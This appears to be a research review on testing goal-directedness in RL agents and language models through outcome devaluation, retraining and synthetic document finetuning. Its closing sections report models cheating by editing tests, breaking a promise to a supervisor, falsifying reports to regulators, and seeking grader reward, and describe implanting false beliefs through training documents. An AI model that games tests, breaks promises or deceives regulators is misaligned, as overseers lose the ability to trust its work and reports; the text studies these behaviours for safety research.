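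A network that fails the combined test may therefore never have learned which lever earns which outcome. One remedy is to train it to predict what it will observe after each press, so that it has to distinguish outcome A from outcome B even when they are worth the same. Another is to put its past experience with the levers back into its context. Lampinen and colleagues found that a system that retrieved the relevant past experience did better on many of their tests.

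If a network has learned what the levers produce but still fails to respond to devaluation, its response to the sight of the levers may be overriding what it learned. Schulz and Scheuber suggest silencing the pathway from cue to response. This should restore sensitivity to devaluation if a strong habit was the cause, but not if the network had learned the outcomes only weakly. The test is possible only in networks where the cue-response pathway can be distinguished from the component that encodes outcomes.

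### Stored predictions of outcomes

A network can pass the combined test without working through the consequences of its actions step by step. It can store a prediction of how much of each outcome will follow an action, and multiply these amounts by the outcomes' current values. In the review by Carvalho and colleagues, the stored predictions are called successor features and written ψ (psi). The value of an action is then:

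Q(s, a, μ) = ψ₁(s, a) × μ₁ + ψ₂(s, a) × μ₂ + …

For the two levers, ψ(left) is (1, 0), meaning one A and no B, and ψ(right) is (0, 1). With the goal input at (1, 1), both levers are worth 1. When A's value drops to 0, the calculation becomes:

left: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

right: 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The agent switches to the right lever on its next choice. This would work even if A arrived ten steps after the press. The stored prediction for A would be somewhat lower, because later outcomes count for less, but one multiplication would still bring the value of the left lever to 0.

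The agent learns ψ in much the same way as a model-free agent learns its action values:

new ψ = old ψ + η × (outcomes received + γ × ψ at the next step − old ψ)

The learning rate is η, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. The agent corrects its predictions whenever they differ from the actual outcomes, regardless of what those outcomes are worth. Therefore, even while both outcomes are worth 1, it learns that left produces A, which nothing trains an agent that learns only from reward to do.

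This agent counts as goal-directed under a devaluation test. But it can't simulate the route to the outcome, which makes it inflexible in two ways.

If the levers swap outcomes, ψ(left) stays at (1, 0) until the agent has pressed left often enough to correct it. An agent that plans with a world model can change its choice as soon as it receives news of the swap. Giving the agent this news after a devaluation test would therefore help distinguish the two kinds of agent.

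Successor features also depend on how the agent behaved when it learned them. Suppose pressing the left lever lets the agent take either A, worth 2, or C, worth 1, while pressing the right lever gives it B, worth 0.5. The agent has always taken A, so it predicts no C after a left press. When A becomes worthless, the best plan is to press left and take C. But the stored predictions make left worth 0 and right worth 0.5, so the agent presses right. An ordinary devaluation test would count this as a pass because the agent switched away from the left lever, even though pressing left was still the better choice.

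Carvalho and colleagues describe a partial solution called generalized policy improvement. The agent stores a separate set of predictions for each of several policies and chooses the action with the highest value under any of them. If one of the stored policies takes C from the cupboard, left is worth 1, so the agent presses it. If the predictions are accurate and the new values are a weighted combination of those used in training, the agent does at least as well as any stored policy.

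### When a flexible agent must have a world model

An agent that can handle enough different goals needs to know how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim. Passing one devaluation test falls far short of the theorem's requirements, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent that passes has a world model.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that don't change. Every state can be reached from every other, and the agent observes the state fully. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

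Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one situation to another. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals with up to 51 subgoals, the error is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1. If the agent is perfect only at goals with up to two subgoals, the bound is about 0.71, which is useless because guessing 0.5 for any probability is never off by more than 0.5.

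The proof uses a series of either-or goals. Suppose a machine sometimes delivers a token. With its first action, the agent commits to getting a token either on at most k of its next 20 tries or on more than k. The safer choice is "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If the agent switches at around k = 15, its policy contains the information that the machine delivers a token about 75 per cent of the time.

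A two-lever test requires nothing like this. Each press produces its outcome immediately, and the experimenter changes the goal once or twice. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no procedure can put useful limits on the probabilities when an agent is optimal only for immediate goals. If an agent that wants B presses right, this suggests at most that right is more likely than left to produce B. The probabilities could be 90 per cent for right and 80 per cent for left, or 10 per cent for right and zero for left.

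In this simple task, the stored prediction "left leads to A" is a small world model, because the outcome is only one step away. Successor features and world models differ in longer tasks, where the order of events matters. The theorem would be much more likely to apply to an agent that handled hundreds of long goals well than to one that changed levers once.

The theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful limit on the error. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

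In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as many networks do, if their failure rate is below one half. An agent's random choice between two equally promising options doesn't reveal their chances of success. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough.

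The theorem also covers agents that observe the world only partially. The theorem's goals concern the actual state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent could have an accurate model and still press a familiar lever out of habit.

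### Lowering a value and replacing a goal

In the tests so far, the goal input has had an entry for the devalued outcome, A. When that entry drops to 0, the network doesn't have to infer what A is worth, so the test is a poor way to tell whether an instrumental goal has become an intrinsic one.

Take the agent that presses left for tokens and spends them on food. If its goal input has an entry for tokens, setting that entry to 0 tests whether the network uses the entry. An agent that had come to value tokens for their own sake might stop collecting them simply because the input now gives them no value. The more informative change is to replace the end goal. The experimenter changes the goal from food to water, which is free at a fountain, and leaves everything about tokens alone. The agent then has to infer that tokens have lost their purpose:

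worth of a token for goal g = chance of reaching g with it − chance of reaching g without it

Suppose the agent gets food 90 per cent of the time with a token and never without one, but reaches the fountain 90 per cent of the time either way. A token is then worth 0.9 when the goal is food and 0 when the goal is water.

Successor features can produce the right answer here without such reasoning. If pressing left has never led to water, the stored prediction of water for that action is 0, so pressing left loses its value as soon as the goal changes. But if there is no fountain and the shop also sells water, an agent that has never bought water there still has a stored prediction of 0, and it stops collecting tokens that it now needs. An experimenter can use both versions of the task, because an agent that infers the worth of tokens should stop collecting them when there is a fountain and keep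 collecting them when the shop is the only source of water.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to reach a goal square in a small maze described in text. When a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When there was a key but no door, it reached the goal in about 99 per cent of runs but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path to the goal, 75 per cent were towards the key.

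In a third maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed over a key that served no purpose. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in an identical maze without the key.

The model left the key alone in 83 per cent of the runs without a door, so it usually acted as if the key was useless. This is too little evidence to conclude that it wants keys. The experimenters also didn't train it to collect keys as a means to something else. In the runs where it took the key, it may have been influenced by text about games, in which picking up a key is nearly always a good idea, or it may have misread the maze. The end goal also stayed the same throughout. The key became useless because the maze changed, and the model received this information as an observation.

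A proper test of a change in end goal would again need held-out combinations of goal and room. The network would learn to pursue food and water in rooms without tokens, and to earn and spend tokens in another room where the goal was always food. The goal in the token room would change to water only at the test. If training had included that combination, the network could have memorized "ignore the token lever when the goal is water" as a separate rule.

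If the network keeps collecting tokens, it may have a lookup response to the lever, or it may not have learned that tokens don't help it get water. It may also be saving them in case the goal changes back to food, which makes sense for an agent whose needs return. The experimenter can rule out saving by ending every episode, in training and at the test, before the goal could change again. The experimenter could then move the tokens to a new lever, as in the test with the closed shop. The network would be a much stronger candidate for having acquired an intrinsic goal if it seeks out the new lever when it could go straight to the fountain, and if other tasks have shown that it has learned tokens can't buy water.

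## Retraining on the changed reward

Many networks have no goal input and can't learn within an episode. To devalue an outcome for such a network, the experimenter has to unfreeze its weights and train it further. This resembles the animal test in that a rat also learns its aversion to a food. But further training can accidentally change the network's response to the levers, even if the levers never appear in the new data.

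### What the new data may contain

Retraining counts as devaluation only if the new data include the outcome but not the action that earns it. The two-lever agent encounters the worthless A and the still valuable B while the levers are absent, as with free deliveries to a frozen network. But here the experimenter updates the weights after these encounters and freezes them again before the extinction test.

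If the network estimates values, the training program can use the encounters to correct its estimate for A. If it has only a policy, the encounters must give it a choice, such as picking A up or walking past, because a policy update makes some actions more likely than others. The position of A then has to vary, as in the test with a goal input, so that the network can't just learn to avoid going left.

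Old data can also violate the condition. Many training programs keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse for training. Suppose the buffer holds thousands of left presses from the original training, each with a reward of 1. If the experimenter recalculates the stored rewards under the new rule, those presses have a reward of 0, and training on them teaches the network to avoid the lever. This has the same effect as a rewarded test, although the network hasn't pressed anything since the change.

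### How training on A can change the levers' values

A network uses the same weights for many inputs, so correcting its output for one input changes its output for others. Let O be the situation in which the network encounters A, and L the situation in which it faces the left lever. One training step on O moves the weights by −η times the gradient of the loss at O, where η is the learning rate and the loss measures how wrong the output at O is. A gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast a quantity rises as that weight rises. To first order, the effect at the lever is:

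change in output at L ≈ −η × (gradient of the output at L) · (gradient of the loss at O)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives a more general formula, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to finetuning language models. In the general formula, the neural tangent kernel measures how similar the two inputs are to the network, and it can change during training.

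The formula contains no term for whether L leads to O. A very small network shows what this can do to a devaluation test. It takes two features of whatever is in front of it, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a value. The second feature, say, is how golden the thing looks. The weights are (0.5, 1), the token A has features (0, 1), and the left lever, which has a brass handle, has features (1, 0.5):

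value of A = 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

value of left lever = 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1

Training on A with a reward of 0 can change only the second weight, because A's first feature is 0. Once the value of A reaches 0, the weights are (0.5, 0) and the left lever is worth 0.5. A right lever with features (2, 0) is still worth 1, as before. The network therefore prefers the right lever in extinction, even though the retraining never included a lever. It has no record of what either lever produces, and it would have the same preference if the left lever had produced B.

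The opposite error is equally easy to construct. With weights (1, 1) and a left lever with features (1, 0), the lever and the token are again both worth 1. Cutting A to 0 changes the weights to (1, 0) but leaves the lever at 1, because the two gradients don't overlap. Even if another part of the agent predicts perfectly that pressing left produces A, the agent will keep pressing unless it uses this prediction to calculate the lever's value.

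Real networks share many weights between inputs, so an overlap of exactly zero would be unusual. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls changes in a network's output on inputs outside the training batch "churn", and describes churn as arguably an innate property of neural networks. The overlap can also have the opposite sign, in which case making A worthless would make the lever more attractive.

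### Which comparisons expose an accidental fall

A fall in lever pressing isn't necessarily accidental just because it comes from overlapping representations. In a network that does no separate planning, every effect of the update on lever pressing comes through this overlap, including any that depends on knowledge. Training may have given the left lever and A similar internal representations because the lever leads to A. The experimenter therefore has to find out where the overlap came from.

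As with a goal input, the most useful comparison is to train several networks from scratch and swap the levers' outcomes in half of them, without changing how the levers look. If devaluing A always reduces pressing on the brass-handled lever, the handle is responsible. If it instead reduces pressing on whichever lever produced A, the networks must have learned which lever produces which outcome.

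A decoy object helps when training a network twice would take too much compute. The experimenter makes two copies of the trained network and retrains one with A devalued and the other with C devalued, where C is a decoy that looks as golden as A but that no lever has ever produced. If left presses fall equally in both copies, the resemblance between A and C is probably enough to explain the drop. A third copy should be trained for equally long with A still worth 1, since any further training may change the network's behaviour a little.

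An experimenter can also calculate part of the answer beforehand. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to use the kernel to predict how a policy will change in a situation outside the training batch, provided the learning rate is small. An experimenter could use this to choose a lever and a token that overlap very little before the network learns to pair them. If they overlap strongly afterward, learning the pairing is a plausible cause, but confirming it would still require the exchanged-outcome comparison.

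### The Local Change Adaptation test

Reinforcement learning researchers use a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which is close to outcome devaluation by weight update. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) based it on experiments that test for model-based behaviour in animals and people.

An agent moves through a space with two end points, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 earns a reward of 4, and reaching T2 earns 2. T1 is surrounded by a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. In the first phase, the agent starts anywhere and learns to head for T1 from most places. The experimenters then cut T1's reward to 1 and start every training episode inside the zone, so the agent encounters the new reward but never the rest of the space. They give it no other signal of the change. From time to time, they freeze all learning, put the agent anywhere in the space, and record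 how it does.

A reward loses 3 per cent of its value with each step of delay, so from a place ten moves from both ends, the route to T1 is worth about 3.04 and the route to T2 about 1.52. After the change, the route to T1 is worth only 0.76. The agent should now head for T2 instead, even from places it hasn't visited since the change.

This doesn't fully meet the outcome-only condition, because the agent still takes the last few steps to T1 and collects the reduced reward, so it is a rewarded test for those steps. But the new data don't include the decision that matters, which is which way to go from outside the zone. T1 is also still the agent's best option from inside the zone, so practice there gives it no reason to move away from T1.

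Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much more training each agent needed, once it could move freely again, before it reliably went to T2. They weighted each training step by the share of test runs that still failed. An agent that planned thoroughly with an accurate model scored 0, even when they cut its learning rate to a tenth or added irrelevant features to its inputs. A planner that updated only the stored value of its current location at each step scored about 1,700, and Q-learning, a standard model-free method, scored about 39,500. A slow learner with a good model therefore wouldn't be mistaken for an agent without one.

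Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to a yes-or-no question. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return in both phases, and they make no judgement about an agent that did badly in the first. They ran three planners on a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. Each planner learned a model and used it to update one stored value per step:

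| Planner | What its model predicts | Which value it updates | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | One step ahead | A random place | Yes |
| mb-1-c | One step ahead | The place where it is | No |
| mb-2-r | Two steps ahead | A random place | No |

All three did about equally well in the first phase. The first planner passed because it updated values at random places, which spread T1's lower value outwards one step at a time until it reached the whole grid. The second updated values only where it stood. During retraining it was always inside the zone, so the lower value never spread outside.

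The third planner failed because a two-step model's predictions depend on an assumption about the second step, and this model had learned from an agent that nearly always moved towards T1. Outside the zone, its predictions still included that move, much as stored successor features depend on how the agent behaved when they were learned.

The two planners that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free agent scored higher than either because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. An experimenter who counted only visits to T1 would have seen the failing planners stop going there and might have concluded that they had taken the new reward into account. As with the single lever, the test must also include the other outcome.

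### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

These planners stored values in tables. The deep learning agents of the time did badly. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, which searches ahead with a learned model, on a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, and it did not adapt effectively to the changed reward. Wan and colleagues think it failed partly for the same reason as the second planner, since MuZero updates values only along the paths it has taken.

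Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets, with 64 × 64 pixel images as input, and neither adapted to the changed reward. PlaNet searches through imagined actions each time it acts. DreamerV2 uses imagined sequences to train a separate policy network, the actor, which alone chooses its actions.

The experimenters also plotted the reward that DreamerV2's model predicted at each position, to check whether it had learned the new rewards. Nobody can run this check on a rat. When the replay buffer kept its old contents, the prediction for T1 stayed too high, so the agent had not fully learned that T1 had lost value. When the experimenters emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with new episodes of random behaviour, the prediction for T1 was right, but the predictions for the rest of the space, including T2,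 were completely wrong. Because of these errors, neither result shows whether the agent had been going to T1 for its reward.

### How replay blocks the change or carries it

A network that trains only on recent experience tends to forget what it learned in other situations. Replay is meant to prevent this by mixing in old experience, but after a devaluation, some of that experience contains outdated rewards.

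Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, measured both sides of this problem with DreamerV2. With a large buffer, the model predicted about 2.5 for T1, whose true reward was now 1. That is the figure one would expect if half the examples of T1 were out of date:

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

With a small buffer, the model correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 but forgot the reward at T2. The solution was to delete old experience only if it was close to new experience. When the agent revisits T1, the buffer drops its oldest records of places near T1 and keeps its records of T2. For PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from whole sequences, the method blanks out the old rewards near T1 but keeps the sequences. The model can then still learn from them how to get to T1, without also learning that the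 reward there is 4.

With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of the older method Dyna-Q all adapted. The success is fairly modest, because the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target and the tasks were easy to explore. Still, it suggests that these agents had failed because of how they handled old data, not because they couldn't use a model.

The timing of the test can also matter. On a small grid, Dyna-Q with a large ordinary buffer would have passed an early test but failed a later one. It came close to the best possible return for a while after the change, then got worse as its experience from outside the zone dropped out of the buffer.

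In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) got similar agents to adapt by giving them separate models for different parts of the space. When an agent received a reward that didn't fit its model of one part, it cleared the old data for that part and retrained only that model. They also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and making the T1 zone slippery after the change.

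Replay can also help the network learn a devaluation, depending on where the old reward is stored. Suppose pressing the left lever makes A appear, and the reward comes one step later, when the agent eats A. The record of the press contains no reward, only the fact that A followed. If rewards count for 10 per cent less when they come one step later, a program that learns values will train the lever's value towards 0.9 times the *current* value of A. Once A is worth 0, replaying the old presses lowers the lever's value from 0.9 to 0. If the reward had arrived with the press itself, each record would contain a reward of 1, and replay would keep pushing the lever's value back up.

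The first version satisfies the outcome-only condition, since no press has ever led to a worthless A. It also uses a true record of what pressing left produced, but that record is in the buffer, and the network itself may never have learned what the lever does. Whether this counts as a pass depends on whether the buffer is part of the agent. Alver and colleagues treat the buffer as a kind of model.

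### World-model agents in 2026

DreamerV3 has since replaced DreamerV2 in much of this research, and recent experiments have mostly changed the environment's dynamics instead of its rewards. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot. An agent that kept its full buffer and continued training averaged a return of 256 in the later part of the run. An agent that discarded all but the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 steps of experience averaged 459. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept everything recovered to around 900, while the one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. A devaluation is probably more like the smaller gravity change, since it changes one fact and leaves nearly all the old experience valid.

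Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, took the opposite approach. They reserved half of DreamerV3's buffer for a random sample of all the agent's past experience, which made it forget earlier Atari games much less. They mention local reward changes as a related problem but do not test one. A buffer like this would presumably preserve A's old reward along with the experience worth keeping.

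Even a correct world model may not change what the agent does. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and kept all its experience. By the end, the actor had lost the behaviour for the second task, with returns of only 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, even though the world model still distinguished that task's successful steps from unrewarded ones as well as it had just after learning the task.

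The reward for that task had never changed. If the experimenter had also been devaluing that reward, the drop would have looked like a response to the devaluation. To find out that it wasn't, the experimenter would have needed a copy of the network given the same further training without the devaluation.

Nijjer next froze the world model and tried to restore the lost behaviour using imagined experience alone. DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. Training the actor to imitate its own best imagined attempts succeeded in all three, within 7,500 updates. So if an agent of this type keeps pressing for a worthless A, the actor may have failed to learn from a model that is already correct. An experimenter could check by using a search program to plan with the same model, as PlaNet does. If the search avoids the left lever, the model has learned that A is worthless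 but the actor isn't using that information. The tasks were small, with three runs each, and Nijjer makes no claim about larger ones.

The separation between model and actor also affects when to freeze the agent. If the experimenter freezes it as soon as the model has learned that A is worthless, the actor will press as before because it hasn't yet practised in imagination. During that practice, the actor imagines pressing left and getting a worthless A. This still meets the outcome-only condition, because the agent's own model supplies the step from the lever to A. If the model had never learned that step, imagined practice couldn't teach it to the actor.

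*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) suggests a more selective way to do the update. It adapts DreamerV3 to changed dynamics by retraining only the part of the model that predicts what happens next and freezing the rest, including the reward predictor. For a devaluation, one would do the reverse and train only the reward predictor, on A and B without the levers. The update then couldn't change what the model predicts will follow a press. It could still lower the reward predicted for the sight of the left lever, because of the overlap described above, but the experimenter could check that prediction directly.

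There seems to be little direct evidence on how current agents would do. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, an October 2026 review, concludes that recent work on continually trained world models leaves open whether an agent can revise the relations that have changed while preserving those that still hold. It treats Wan and colleagues' results as a warning that planning with a model is not enough. The local-forgetting and partial-model results show that methods built for such revision can achieve it on small tasks.

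### Whether it is still the same agent

A devaluation test is meant to reveal why the original agent pressed the lever. After a weight update, the network being tested is not quite the same agent. A rat also changes when it acquires an aversion, but one bout of illness presumably doesn't give it a new set of goals, whereas a weight update could plausibly do that to a network.

Researchers retrained copies of a small agent that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, on single aims such as hunting cows. They then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original agent, which had about 5 million weights. Transplanting only 500 to 50,000 of them, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the agent's weights, was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copies. The transplants seemed to strengthen reflexes tied to particular goals, and there was no sign of a general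 planner that could be directed at any goal.

The number of weights an update changes is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent's goals have survived it. Further training with a worthless A could leave the old reasons for pressing in place and add a new reflex to avoid golden things. The agent would then press less because of the reflex.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents carry over from one stage of training to the next. Across more than 100 training sequences, they trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and retrained most of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted which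 object the agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. However, a model that ignored order predicted the overall data almost as well as one that accounted for it.

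Training on one object also changed the value of others. In Brown and Young's model, training an agent from scratch on one goal changes another object's value in proportion to the similarity between the two, as measured by the network. This is the same gradient overlap, with a few features in place of millions of weights. Some similarities were negative, so training on crosses tended to make rings less attractive.

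The experiments used one network design, one kind of maze and a single run per agent, and no stage made an earlier goal worthless, so they provide only indirect evidence about devaluation. Still, they give reason to expect that retraining on A will leave part of A's old value in place and shift the values of similar objects. A sensible precaution is to measure the network's preferences among several unrelated objects before and after the update. If those preferences have changed as much as its preference for A, the update has done more than convey A's new value.

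Retraining the token-earning agent on worthless tokens is a poor test of whether it wants tokens instrumentally or intrinsically, because the retraining may remove their value in either case. Setting the tokens' entry in a goal input to 0 has the same drawback. A better test is to retrain the agent on worthless food, with no tokens in the new data, and then see whether it still works for tokens. If it stops, and the comparisons rule out an accidental fall, it probably wanted tokens for the food. If it continues, it may value tokens in themselves, or the update on food may not have changed the weights behind its response to tokens.

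## Training a language model on documents about the change

A language model can learn from text that food or tokens have become worthless, without encountering either. An experimenter can generate documents about the closure of the token shop, train the model on them, and freeze its weights again before the test. This training does not reward any action, and the prompt contains no announcement that the model could disbelieve or recognise as part of a test.

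### From a described world to a weight update

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning. Højmark and colleagues carried it out in four steps:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the chosen claim is true, with background that makes the claim believable.
2. A language model split the description into separate facts.
3. The same model expanded the facts into thousands of documents in different formats, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
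4. They trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, one piece at a time.

For the closed shop, the description might explain that the company that ran it went bankrupt in March and that no other shop accepts its tokens. The documents could include a local newspaper report, a letter from an annoyed customer and the minutes of a creditors' meeting.

Researchers often generate the documents in stages to make them more varied. The pipeline in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type, and one to ten documents per idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and, if each number from one to ten is equally likely, about 180,000 documents.

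The last step works like a language model's original training. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the piece that follows. If a document begins "The token shop has" and the model gives the next word, "closed", a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts the weights to make "closed" more likely. If its probability rose to 0.6, the loss would fall to 0.5.

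The model might learn little more than the wording from a single sentence. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared varied documents with paraphrases of the original description and found that variety was a key reason models used the claim in other contexts.

As with other retraining, the documents can describe the outcome but not the action that leads to it. They also shouldn't describe AI agents that gave up collecting tokens, because the model could simply imitate those agents. Højmark and colleagues checked every description for this problem. Documents can change what a model tends to do as well as what it believes. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat for a high score but contained no examples of it. This alone could make the models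 cheat more or less. Anthropic also trains Claude on documents that reflect the company's written principles for the model, in order to improve its behaviour.

### How firmly the new beliefs hold

Slocum and colleagues measured how closely implanted claims behave like knowledge from a model's original training. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 false claims, implanted one at a time, ranged from plausible news to violations of basic physics.

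One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use this claim, the researchers gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents generally used all but the most absurd implanted claims in such tasks. So did models that received the claims in a persuasive prompt.

When the researchers told the models that they had been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained models mostly kept it. The document-trained models also kept it over four rounds of debate with another model. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes).

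Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, detected most of the false claims. But it missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier news.

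Training on documents is promising for a devaluation test in which a shop closes, because that is plausible news. The belief that food no longer relieves hunger would be much harder to implant. One model, trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

That model did not consistently treat the law as either true or false. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models generally have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. So, as when the news comes in a prompt, giving the model a free choice between a token and something else of value is a better test of whether it has absorbed the change than asking it a question.

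### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues used document training to study whether models act to get high scores from their grader, the automated process that evaluates their outputs. They call this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour because graders usually reward what users and developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader and compared the copies' behaviour.

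Most of the experiments used choices of programming style with no right answer. For example, a Python program can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression (a comprehension). One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Both then wrote programs from prompts that mentioned none of these preferences. The researchers did the same with two other style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law in place of the users.

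Each authority's preference had its own set of 4,600 documents, or about 10 million text tokens. Each copy of the model made one pass through two opposed sets. The sets differed in length by no more than about 450 tokens, so neither authority had an advantage in volume.

If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, the measure is the gap in log-odds between the copies:

gap = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions) − logit R(grader prefers loops)

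where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

Suppose each copy writes 100 programs, and comprehensions appear in 90 from the first copy and 30 from the second. The researchers' method in effect adds one imaginary program of each kind to each count, so that a rate of 0 or 100 per cent doesn't produce an infinite value:

gap = ln(91/11) − ln(31/71) = 2.11 + 0.83 = 2.94

A positive gap means that the model's output agrees with the grader, and a gap of 0 means that swapping the beliefs made no difference. Log-odds help when a style is already very common, because a rise of one percentage point, from 98 to 99 per cent, roughly doubles the odds.

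### Models with a known aim

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to follow one authority in tasks where the authorities disagreed, and kept the runs where it complied. The model then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own goal, and they trained on the result.

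On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. For example, one copy of the grader-pleasing version believed that its grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, while another copy believed the reverse. The rates at which the two copies used comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points.

The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear, as it slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and training had moved it towards users on all four sets. That is plausible, but it also means that the sign of a gap doesn't always identify a model's aim.

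A second check used models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before the training and 15 after.

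### The o3 results

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, style choice and direction of belief. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

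They also tested whether the model keeps a promise, which matters more than its programming style. To get access for a coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other was trained on documents in which these demands are swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition. The last column shows the result of applying the log-odds formula to these rates.

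| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its rate before any document training, so nearly all of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

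At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents had reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what it believed about the grader. Without the second copy for comparison, this general effect could have been mistaken for a response to the news about the grader.

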